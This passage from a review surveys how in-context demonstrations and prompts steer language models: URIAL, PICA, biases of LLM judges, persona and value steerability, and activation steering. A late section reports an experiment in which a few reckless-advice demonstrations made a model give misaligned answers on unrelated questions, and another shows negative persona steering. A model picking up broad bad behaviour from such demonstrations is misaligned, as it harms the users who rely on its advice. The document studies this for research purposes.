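One experiment in the same study comes close to separating style from values. The researchers kept URIAL's questions but had GPT-4 write the answers. GPT-4's answer to the question about torturing a friend expresses sympathy, warns against revenge and suggests talking to the friend. It is plainly against torture but contains no refusal, while URIAL's answer includes the sentence "However, I cannot assist with that request."

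The researchers then inserted that sentence into GPT-4's answer. These are the average grades on the 100 safety questions:

| Demonstrations | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL's answers | 4.97 | 4.95 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4's answers | 3.50 | 3.84 | 4.92 |
| GPT-4's answers with the extra sentence | 3.88 | 4.36 | 4.93 |

Adding one sentence to one demonstration recovered about a quarter of the lost safety score in the 7B model and nearly half in the 13B model. These two models seem to have copied a way of refusing, since they shouldn't have needed the sentence if they had picked up the attitude behind GPT-4's answer. The 70B model did well with or without the sentence, perhaps because it inferred the attitude or because it already tended to refuse once prompted to act as an assistant.

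The experiment also shows that longer answers don't always score higher. With GPT-4's demonstrations, the 7B model wrote 406 words on average, almost twice as many as with URIAL's, and its overall score fell from 4.19 to 3.84.

### What tuning changes and how far a prompt can copy it

Style and content are hard to separate in long answers, because a longer answer can also contain more information. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared base Llama-2-7B, the same model with URIAL, and its tuned version. They sampled five answers to each of 434 controversial questions, such as whether talent can be inherited, and 50 other open-ended questions.

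On the controversial questions, URIAL's answers were more than five times as long as the base model's, and the tuned model's were eleven times as long. GPT-4 graded the base model's answers 2.21 for helpfulness, URIAL's 4.00 and the tuned model's 4.78. The tuned model gave much the same answer each time, which earlier researchers had taken as a loss of diversity. Lake and colleagues found that its answer usually combined material the base model had spread over several answers. When a base answer contained something the tuned answer left out, the base answer was usually unhelpful. The base model also tended to answer yes or no, while the tuned model more often presented both sides. "Overton pluralism" in the paper's title means offering a range of reasonable views within one answer.

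They then tried to make base models reproduce the tuned models' answers. Pairing URIAL's questions with the tuned model's answers worked better than using URIAL's handwritten answers, and demonstrations on similar questions worked better still. With the best prompt, the word overlap between the base model's answers and the tuned model's was 0.33 on the open-ended questions, compared with 0.34 among the tuned model's own answers. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

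That best prompt contained a summary of the answer the base model was supposed to imitate, and the study generally counted the closest of several attempts. The result is good evidence that a base model can produce such answers, but much weaker evidence that a few demonstrations will reliably make it do so.

### The first ten tokens

*Take Off the Training Wheels!* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined where demonstrations change a model's predictions. It compared Llama-2-7B's next-token probabilities with and without demonstrations on 100 chat examples. The largest relevant differences were at the separator tokens, which mark the end of the question, and at the start of the answer. At the separators, two different sets of demonstrations had very similar effects. This suggests that the model was mostly learning the general task of answering like an assistant, which it could learn from either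 set.

Zhao and colleagues saw the same early effect with URIAL, though in both comparisons the model was processing an existing answer. In a stronger test, Liu and colleagues had the model generate the first ten tokens with demonstrations in the prompt, then removed the demonstrations and had it finish the answer. Their full method, PICA (Progressive In-Context Alignment), also saves the model's internal state at the separators and reinserts it after removing the demonstrations. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval against text-davinci-003, in percent.

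| Demonstrations | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 33.7 | 43.3 |
| Present throughout | 42.5 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Present for the first ten tokens | 42.1 | 58.1 | 62.8 |
| PICA | 45.9 | 62.8 | 66.4 |

Generating only the first ten tokens with demonstrations preserved at least 93% of the gain for every model. The opening can determine whether the text is an answer at all, whether it refuses, and whether it starts with a greeting or an explanation. The base model then mostly has to continue from there. PICA's lead over ordinary prompting is less certain, because Liu and colleagues used AlpacaEval win rates to choose how many of the model's layers to alter.

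Demonstrations still affect an answer after its opening. On just-eval-instruct, removing them after ten tokens lowered Llama-2-13B's depth score from 4.37 to 3.60 and its engagement score from 4.24 to 3.48. PICA also often did badly on requests for lists, where the model has to keep finding new items.

### What judges reward

If demonstrations mainly change style, their scores depend heavily on which style the judge prefers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. Other pairs matched an answer with an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. Each figure is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the named version minus the share in which it preferred the other, so zero means no net preference.

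| Judge | Markdown | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The judges strongly preferred markdown, more than human readers did. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

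GPT-4o, the near-neutral judge, also graded RIDE's demonstrations and the tests of URIAL's components. This is only partly reassuring about those results, because Soumik asked for an overall preference between two answers. A judge that grades a single answer for "depth" and "engagement" will tend to give fuller and warmer text higher scores, even if it has no general bias towards either, because the criteria favour both.

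Evidence on newer judges is mixed, especially for length:

- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length bias below 0.011 on MT-Bench for all 21 judges tested, and describes this as an order of magnitude smaller than effects in studies from 2023.
- In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer of two summaries won about 74% of the pairs with a clear verdict, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Nothing held quality constant in that comparison, so the longer summaries may have been better.
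- Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested 15 judges for nine biases. Five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. Cheaper judges called typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, were more biased. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical one's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

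The old assumption that judges score long answers higher is therefore unreliable for current models, though it probably holds for many of the GPT-4 judgments behind the demonstration studies of 2023 and 2024. Someone choosing demonstrations now would have to test the particular judge, since it could be biased toward either long or short answers.

### How selection picks up the judge's taste

A small bias in a judge can have a large effect on which demonstration wins. Write a candidate's average grade as

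$$m_c = u_c + b f_c + \varepsilon_c.$$

Here $u_c$ is the true quality of the answers that candidate $c$ leads to, $f_c$ is how strongly those answers show some feature, such as headings, and $b$ is how much the judge overrates that feature. The last term is random error, which shrinks with more inputs, but $b f_c$ does not.

Suppose there are 100 candidates, each scored on enough inputs to make luck negligible. True quality has a standard deviation of 0.10 points across the candidates, the judge's bonus for headings has a standard deviation of 0.20, and the two are independent and normally distributed. The top scorer will lead the average candidate by about 0.56 points, with 0.11 coming from true quality and 0.45 from the bonus. Selecting with an unbiased judge would give a candidate 0.25 points better than average in true quality. If the same biased judge graded a held-out set, the lead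 would still be 0.56 points, because the answers to new questions have headings too.

These numbers are invented, but the bonus plausibly varies more than the quality. A demonstration can add headings to nearly every answer much more easily than it can make nearly every answer more accurate. The damage is smaller if the feature tends to go with better answers, and larger if it makes answers worse.

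### What controls can show

Length correction is the easiest control to apply. If a demonstration's advantage disappears after the correction, the judge was probably rewarding length. The correction can't detect a preference for markdown or a cheerful tone. It can also remove real improvements, since Lake and colleagues found that longer answers from a tuned model often contain more useful material.

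A second judge helps only if its biases differ from the first one's. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 could both rate a demonstration as excellent because both favor markdown. They differ on length, however, so if a demonstration wins with Gemini and loses with Claude, length may be the reason. Better instructions can help too. Soumik had judges reason step by step, score five criteria and see each pair in both orders, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%. That figure measures overall agreement, which can rise even if the judge still favors markdown.

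Human ratings show whether the intended readers prefer the same answers as the judge model. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compared spoken conversations with AI models, human raters also had a length bias, 12.9% against 17.3% for the judge models. If the aim is to please users, only the difference between those figures is clearly the judge's error. In the PICA study, graduate students preferred the prompted Mistral model in 35.4% of comparisons and its tuned version in 24.1%, and the rest were ties. The automatic grades also favored the prompted model, so biases specific to the judge are unlikely to explain that result.

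A more direct control is to change only the suspected feature. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests judges this way, and when testing for biases other than length, it uses only pairs in which the worse answer is at most twice as long as the better one. For demonstrations, a researcher could rewrite the answers as plain prose of the same length and grade them again. If the gain disappears, formatting probably caused it. The rewriting has to preserve the content, which RIDE's restyling did not always do.

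Testing for values requires a different method, because a polite, well-organised answer can express almost any values. One way is to ask questions that force a choice, such as whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth, and have the judge record only which option the answer recommends. If a demonstration changes these recommendations on unfamiliar dilemmas, it has changed more than the style of the answers.

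## How reliably can demonstrations steer a model towards a chosen persona or group?

Most people want clear and accurate answers, so a single scale for grading clarity and accuracy can serve nearly everyone. But people differ over how religious, deferential or blunt an answer should be, so demonstrations that suit one group may put off another. When the target is a particular persona or group, the useful measure is steerability, which is how far a prompt can move a model's answers from their starting point towards that target.

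A model can score high with demonstrations even if they barely changed its behavior. Suppose the target group likes cautious advice. Model A gives cautious advice 88% of the time without demonstrations and 92% with them, while model B goes from 20% to 70%. A's final score is higher, but the demonstrations raised it by only 4 percentage points, compared with 50 for B. If the next group likes bold advice, A's 92% is no evidence that demonstrations can make A give it.

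Which model PICLe's demonstrations steer more depends on the measure. Llama-2 had a higher final score than Vicuna, but Vicuna gained more, at 28.5 points against 22.6. As a share of the maximum possible gain for each model, Llama-2's gain was larger, at 66% against 57%.

### Steering the same model both ways

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that measures how far prompts move a model. It uses the same persona statements as PICLe and splits those for each trait into two sets. Statements from the first set steer the model and go into the system prompt after the words "You abide by the following principles". The second set is used to profile the model, which has to answer whether it would make each statement. Half of the profiling statements fit the trait and half contradict it, to offset any habit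 of answering yes. The steering statements come without questions, so they are a simplified kind of demonstration.

The answers give a distribution, between 0 and 1, for the probability that the model shows the trait. Write $p$ for the distribution without steering and $p_k^+$ for the one after $k$ statements in favour of the trait. Let $\hat{p}^+$ and $\hat{p}^-$ be the distributions if every answer had shown the trait or its opposite. The index for steering towards the trait is

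$$\gamma_k^+ = \frac{W(p, \hat{p}^+) - W(p_k^+, \hat{p}^+)}{W(\hat{p}^+, \hat{p}^-)}.$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The index for steering away from the trait has the same form, with the opposite end as the target. In practice, each index is roughly the change in the model's average. If a model gives agreeable answers 70% of the time and one statement raises this to 85%, the index is about 0.15. If a hostile statement instead lowers it from 70% to 20%, the index in that direction is about 0.50.

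The table shows how a single statement affects personality traits and preferences. The last column is the sum of the two indices, which gives the distance between the model steered one way and the other, as a share of the full range.

| Tuned model | Towards the trait | Away from it | Distance between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
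| Phi-3-medium | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Granite-13B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Granite-7B | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

Miehling and colleagues conclude that models tend to be easier to steer in the negative direction. Some of that asymmetry arises because the index divides by the full range and not by the distance the model had left to move. Llama-3-8B moved down by 0.66, so it must have started at about 0.66 or higher and could have moved up by at most 0.34. Its upward move of 0.20 was therefore at least 59% of the distance available. The starting point can't explain the differences in the last column, though. Some models are much harder to move than others in either direction.

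Adding more statements usually moved a model further, but with Phi-3-medium it sometimes had the opposite effect. The benchmark uses yes-or-no answers, and the only free-text evidence is a few examples. In one, a single statement about ignoring other people's needs led Llama-3-8B to write that it loves to "stir the pot".

Newer models also vary in how easily they can be steered. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) instructed ten models to express a value more or less strongly. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed a lot in both directions, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 changed little, especially when told to express a value less strongly. Some values, such as hedonism, were easy to strengthen but hard to weaken, the reverse of the pattern in the table.

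### Unusual combinations of traits

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) tested whether models can write as people who hold an opinion that is unusual for their group. They report that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. Each prompt described a persona by a group and an opinion, such as a liberal who supports more military spending. A persona counted as unusual if belonging to the group made the opinion less likely in Pew Research Center survey data. The model wrote statements from the persona's point of view, and GPT-4 judged which side of the issue each one supported.

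The figures are the percentages of statements on the requested side, averaged over seven models.

| Subject | Typical persona | Unusual persona |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 82.8 | 78.1 |

Although the prompt stated the opinion outright, about a quarter of the statements for unusual political personas took the wrong side. The models sometimes fell back on the group's stereotypical view. The size of the drop from usual to unusual personas varied by model and topic. On politics, Tulu-2-7B dropped from 90.0% to 63.8% and GPT-3.5 from 100.0% to 83.5%, but on gender GPT-3.5 did equally well with usual and unusual personas.

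These are final scores with no starting point subtracted. A model's default answers to the survey questions are a poor guide to where it can be steered in free text. They predicted the side it was easier to steer towards only 51.5% of the time.

The score also doesn't measure variety, so a model that repeats one stereotype can score as well as one that portrays many different people. Llama-based models tuned with human feedback (RLHF) took the requested side 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.1% for those with only supervised fine-tuning. But the RLHF models' statements for a given persona were much more alike, with semantic diversity up to 58.2% lower.

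The study steered models from 2023 using only descriptions. It did not test demonstrations, which might work better because they could show an unusual combination directly.

### Countries and online communities

Choenni and Shutova (2025), in *Self-Alignment*, used demonstrations to steer models towards the majority opinion in a country, taken from the World Values Survey. They turned 237 survey questions into fill-in-the-gap sentences, such as "Religion is _ to me", each with two possible answers. Each prompt contained five other sentences from the survey, completed with the majority's answers. For example, a question about immigration and terrorism might follow sentences that relate immigration to crime, jobs or cultural diversity.

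They compared four ways of choosing the five demonstrations:

- at random from the whole survey
- at random from the test question's category, such as religious values
- by overlap in wording, within the category
- by overlap in wording, across the whole survey

The last method did best and both random methods did worse, so relevance mattered and category labels were unnecessary. With Llama-3-8B, in English and with the United States as the target, it improved the answers to 73% of the questions that the model had not already answered perfectly. Shuffling the demonstrations did not change that figure. Mistral and Gemini 1.5 Pro improved on 70% of such questions, Command R on 65% and BLOOMZ on 51%. The demonstrations also worsened the answers to 8% of questions for Command R and 18% for Llama. In other languages, with the matching countries as targets, results varied widely. Llama improved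 on 76% of questions in Romanian, while Mistral improved on 59% and got worse on 33%.

The paper describes these results as the effect on "misaligned examples", meaning test questions that the model got wrong at least once in ten attempts. All the demonstrations had the majority's answer.

Choosing the questions this way probably inflates the percentages. If a model has a 95% chance of getting a question right on each attempt, it has about a 40% chance of missing at least once in ten attempts, which would put the question in the test. Another ten attempts without demonstrations would then look like an improvement about two times in three. The test also leaves out the questions that the model got right every time, where demonstrations could only do harm. The result for Command R is more convincing, because for most of the questions it got wrong, it was wrong on nearly every attempt. The ranking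 of the four selection methods is also more reliable than the 73% figure, since the same bias affects all of them.

Online communities seem to be harder targets than national majorities. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities, such as parents and people who choose not to have children. The prompt for each multiple-choice question included 12 demonstrations on the same topic, answered in the community's manner. GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations, the questions and the answer key from real comments. Larger models did better, but the best reached only about 65% accuracy, compared with the 81% that the paper reports for human experts. That comparison may be unfair to the models, because the people in the validation study chose between only two answers, and the paper also reports 0.815 as a measure of agreement corrected for chance.

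### Working out what one person wants

A user's past reactions to a model's answers are another source of demonstrations. They are harder to use than survey responses, since the model has to work out the preference behind them. It's also hard to test whether the model is using them. If 80% of users like detailed answers, a model that ignores the history and always gives detail will still please 80% of users.

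*In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* (2025) removes this shortcut. In its synthetic tests, any of the candidate answers to a question can be the preferred one, depending on the user's history. With two candidates and histories that favour each equally often, a model that ignores the history would be right only half the time. Off-the-shelf models struggled to predict which answer a user would prefer and to write one. Fine-tuning was almost necessary, and fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters did better than off-the-shelf ones. Selecting the training answers with a personalised reward model improved the writing further. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) likewise trains a model to infer a user's preferences from a few labelled examples.

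Ordinary tuning may be part of the reason tuned models make weak use of examples. Sorensen and colleagues propose a remedy called Spectrum Tuning, which trains a base model on shuffled sequences, each from one source, such as one person's survey answers. On multiple-choice tasks from sources outside the training data, Spectrum Tuning matched the base model's accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat it in three and did worse in two.

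In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side of a disagreement about values, such as individual freedom versus the good of the group. At intervals during training, they instructed each model to answer from one side and then from the other, and counted a question as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. All three models were highly steerable at first but became harder to steer towards the opposing side as training continued.

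In most failures, the model could no longer tell which answer matched the opposing view. Training Llama a little more on that recognition task alone raised its steerability from near zero to over 90%, and it mostly kept its new default. The recognition prompts resembled the steering prompts, so some of the recovery may be due to familiar wording. The experiment used instructions, but a model that can't recognise a view from its description is unlikely to infer it from examples.

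### Demonstrations, instructions and activation steering

If a preference can be put into words, the simplest approach is to tell the model what it is. Another option is activation steering, which changes the model's internal state as it writes, usually by adding a fixed vector, and so requires access to the weights. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on 72 targets covering personality, sentiment and features of language. GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers on how well they showed the target, how well they followed the user's request and how fluent they were. The table combines the three grades into a score from 0 to 4, averaged over all the targets.

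| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Instruction | 3.10 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Three demonstrations | 3.12 | 3.24 | 3.35 |
| Best activation method | 2.56 | 2.18 | 2.22 |

The researchers appear to have added the three demonstrations to the instruction. If so, the instruction moved the models by more than 2.2 points and the demonstrations added between 0.02 and 0.45. Each demonstration paired an answer that fitted the target with one that didn't. The researchers drew the demonstrations at random, so well-chosen ones might add more. They did not test demonstrations without the instruction.

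The effect of demonstrations also depended on how specific the target was. For a broad target such as "sound independent", a few demonstrations gave most of the benefit. When the target required an exact phrase, adding more demonstrations was less useful and sometimes harmful. On Gemma, activation steering performed about as well as prompting for broad targets but much worse when the answer had to contain particular words.

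Activation methods have since improved. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained a method to imitate the internal effect of an instruction, which varies in strength from word to word. They compared methods on three unwanted traits, including sycophancy, with steering strength set so that the text was as coherent as it was with instructions. On a 100-point scale of how much the text showed the trait, the new method scored between 83.9 and 96.4 on three small models, and instructions scored between 71.6 and 95.7. A common older method scored 35 or less. Most of the new method's lead came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

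Large current models respond well to instructions about values. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared a neutral prompt with prompts that argued for or against a value. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro shifted as intended in both directions on all ten values, and even the least steerable of the ten models did so on seven. The test counts even a tiny shift in the intended direction as a success, so it shows how consistently the models shift more than how far.

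*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested prompts that included a written profile of a simulated user's tastes. For six models, adding the profile multiplied the odds that the user would prefer the new answer to the ordinary one by about 2.6 to 3.7. Anyone choosing demonstrations for a current model should therefore compare them with a short written description of the target. Comparing them with an empty prompt would credit them with an effect that one sentence could produce.

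### Effects on unrelated questions

Demonstrations on one subject can change a model's answers on others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when narrow examples of bad behaviour lead to bad behaviour on many subjects. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight examples of reckless advice in Gemini 3.1 Pro's prompt, either all about money or all about extreme sports. They asked 64 other questions, and a judge model flagged the misaligned answers. For comparison, they gave the model the same advice as documents to consult.

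With the documents, fewer than 1% of the answers were misaligned. With the demonstrations, the rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for money and 31.6 points higher for sports. The effect was almost as large on 35 questions that had nothing to do with money, danger, medicine or breaking the law. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten different sets of demonstrations on each subject, and every set raised the rate, by 11 to 44 points.

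The effect depended even more on the model. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect, of 10.9 points for money, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. On Gemini, the financial examples had the strongest effect when there were two to eight of them, about as many as most demonstration sets for alignment contain.

The examples were deliberately bad. Safe advice of similar length produced no misaligned answers, even when the prompt told the model to continue in the same way, so ordinary demonstrations need not be dangerous. But a scoring set drawn from one subject could miss a broad change of this kind, so a held-out set should include questions unrelated to the demonstrations.

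### Dependable targets and tests

Demonstrations have worked best for steering a model towards a person's writing style. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* describes a method that needs fewer than ten examples of a user's writing. The method also adds the model's failed attempts to the prompt, with explanations of what was wrong. A judge model preferred the method's outputs to those of the previous best method in up to 91.5% of comparisons.

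*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) compares outputs with what users actually wrote, so its results don't depend on a judge's taste. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, putting examples in the prompt beat every method that used a reward model to guide the output. At 7 billion, the lead was about 3 points on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap. The study also found that reward models whose ranking accuracy differed by 20 points could lead to almost identical output. An alignment score that ranks existing answers well may therefore be a poor guide to what the model will write.

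Style is probably the easiest target because every example displays it. Demonstrations also steer a model fairly reliably towards majority opinions when they closely resemble the question, as in the survey study. They are much less reliable for a single person's preferences, unless the model has been trained to use examples. Describing the person more fully may not help. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, concludes that richer personas do not make models faithful to individuals.

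A good test of a demonstration set is to build a second set for the opposite preference and run both on the same held-out questions. If demonstrations of blunt advice produce blunt answers 80% of the time and demonstrations of gentle advice produce blunt answers 70% of the time, the choice of set accounts for only 10 percentage points. It's best to run this test separately for each persona or group, since an average across them can hide the ones for which steering fails.
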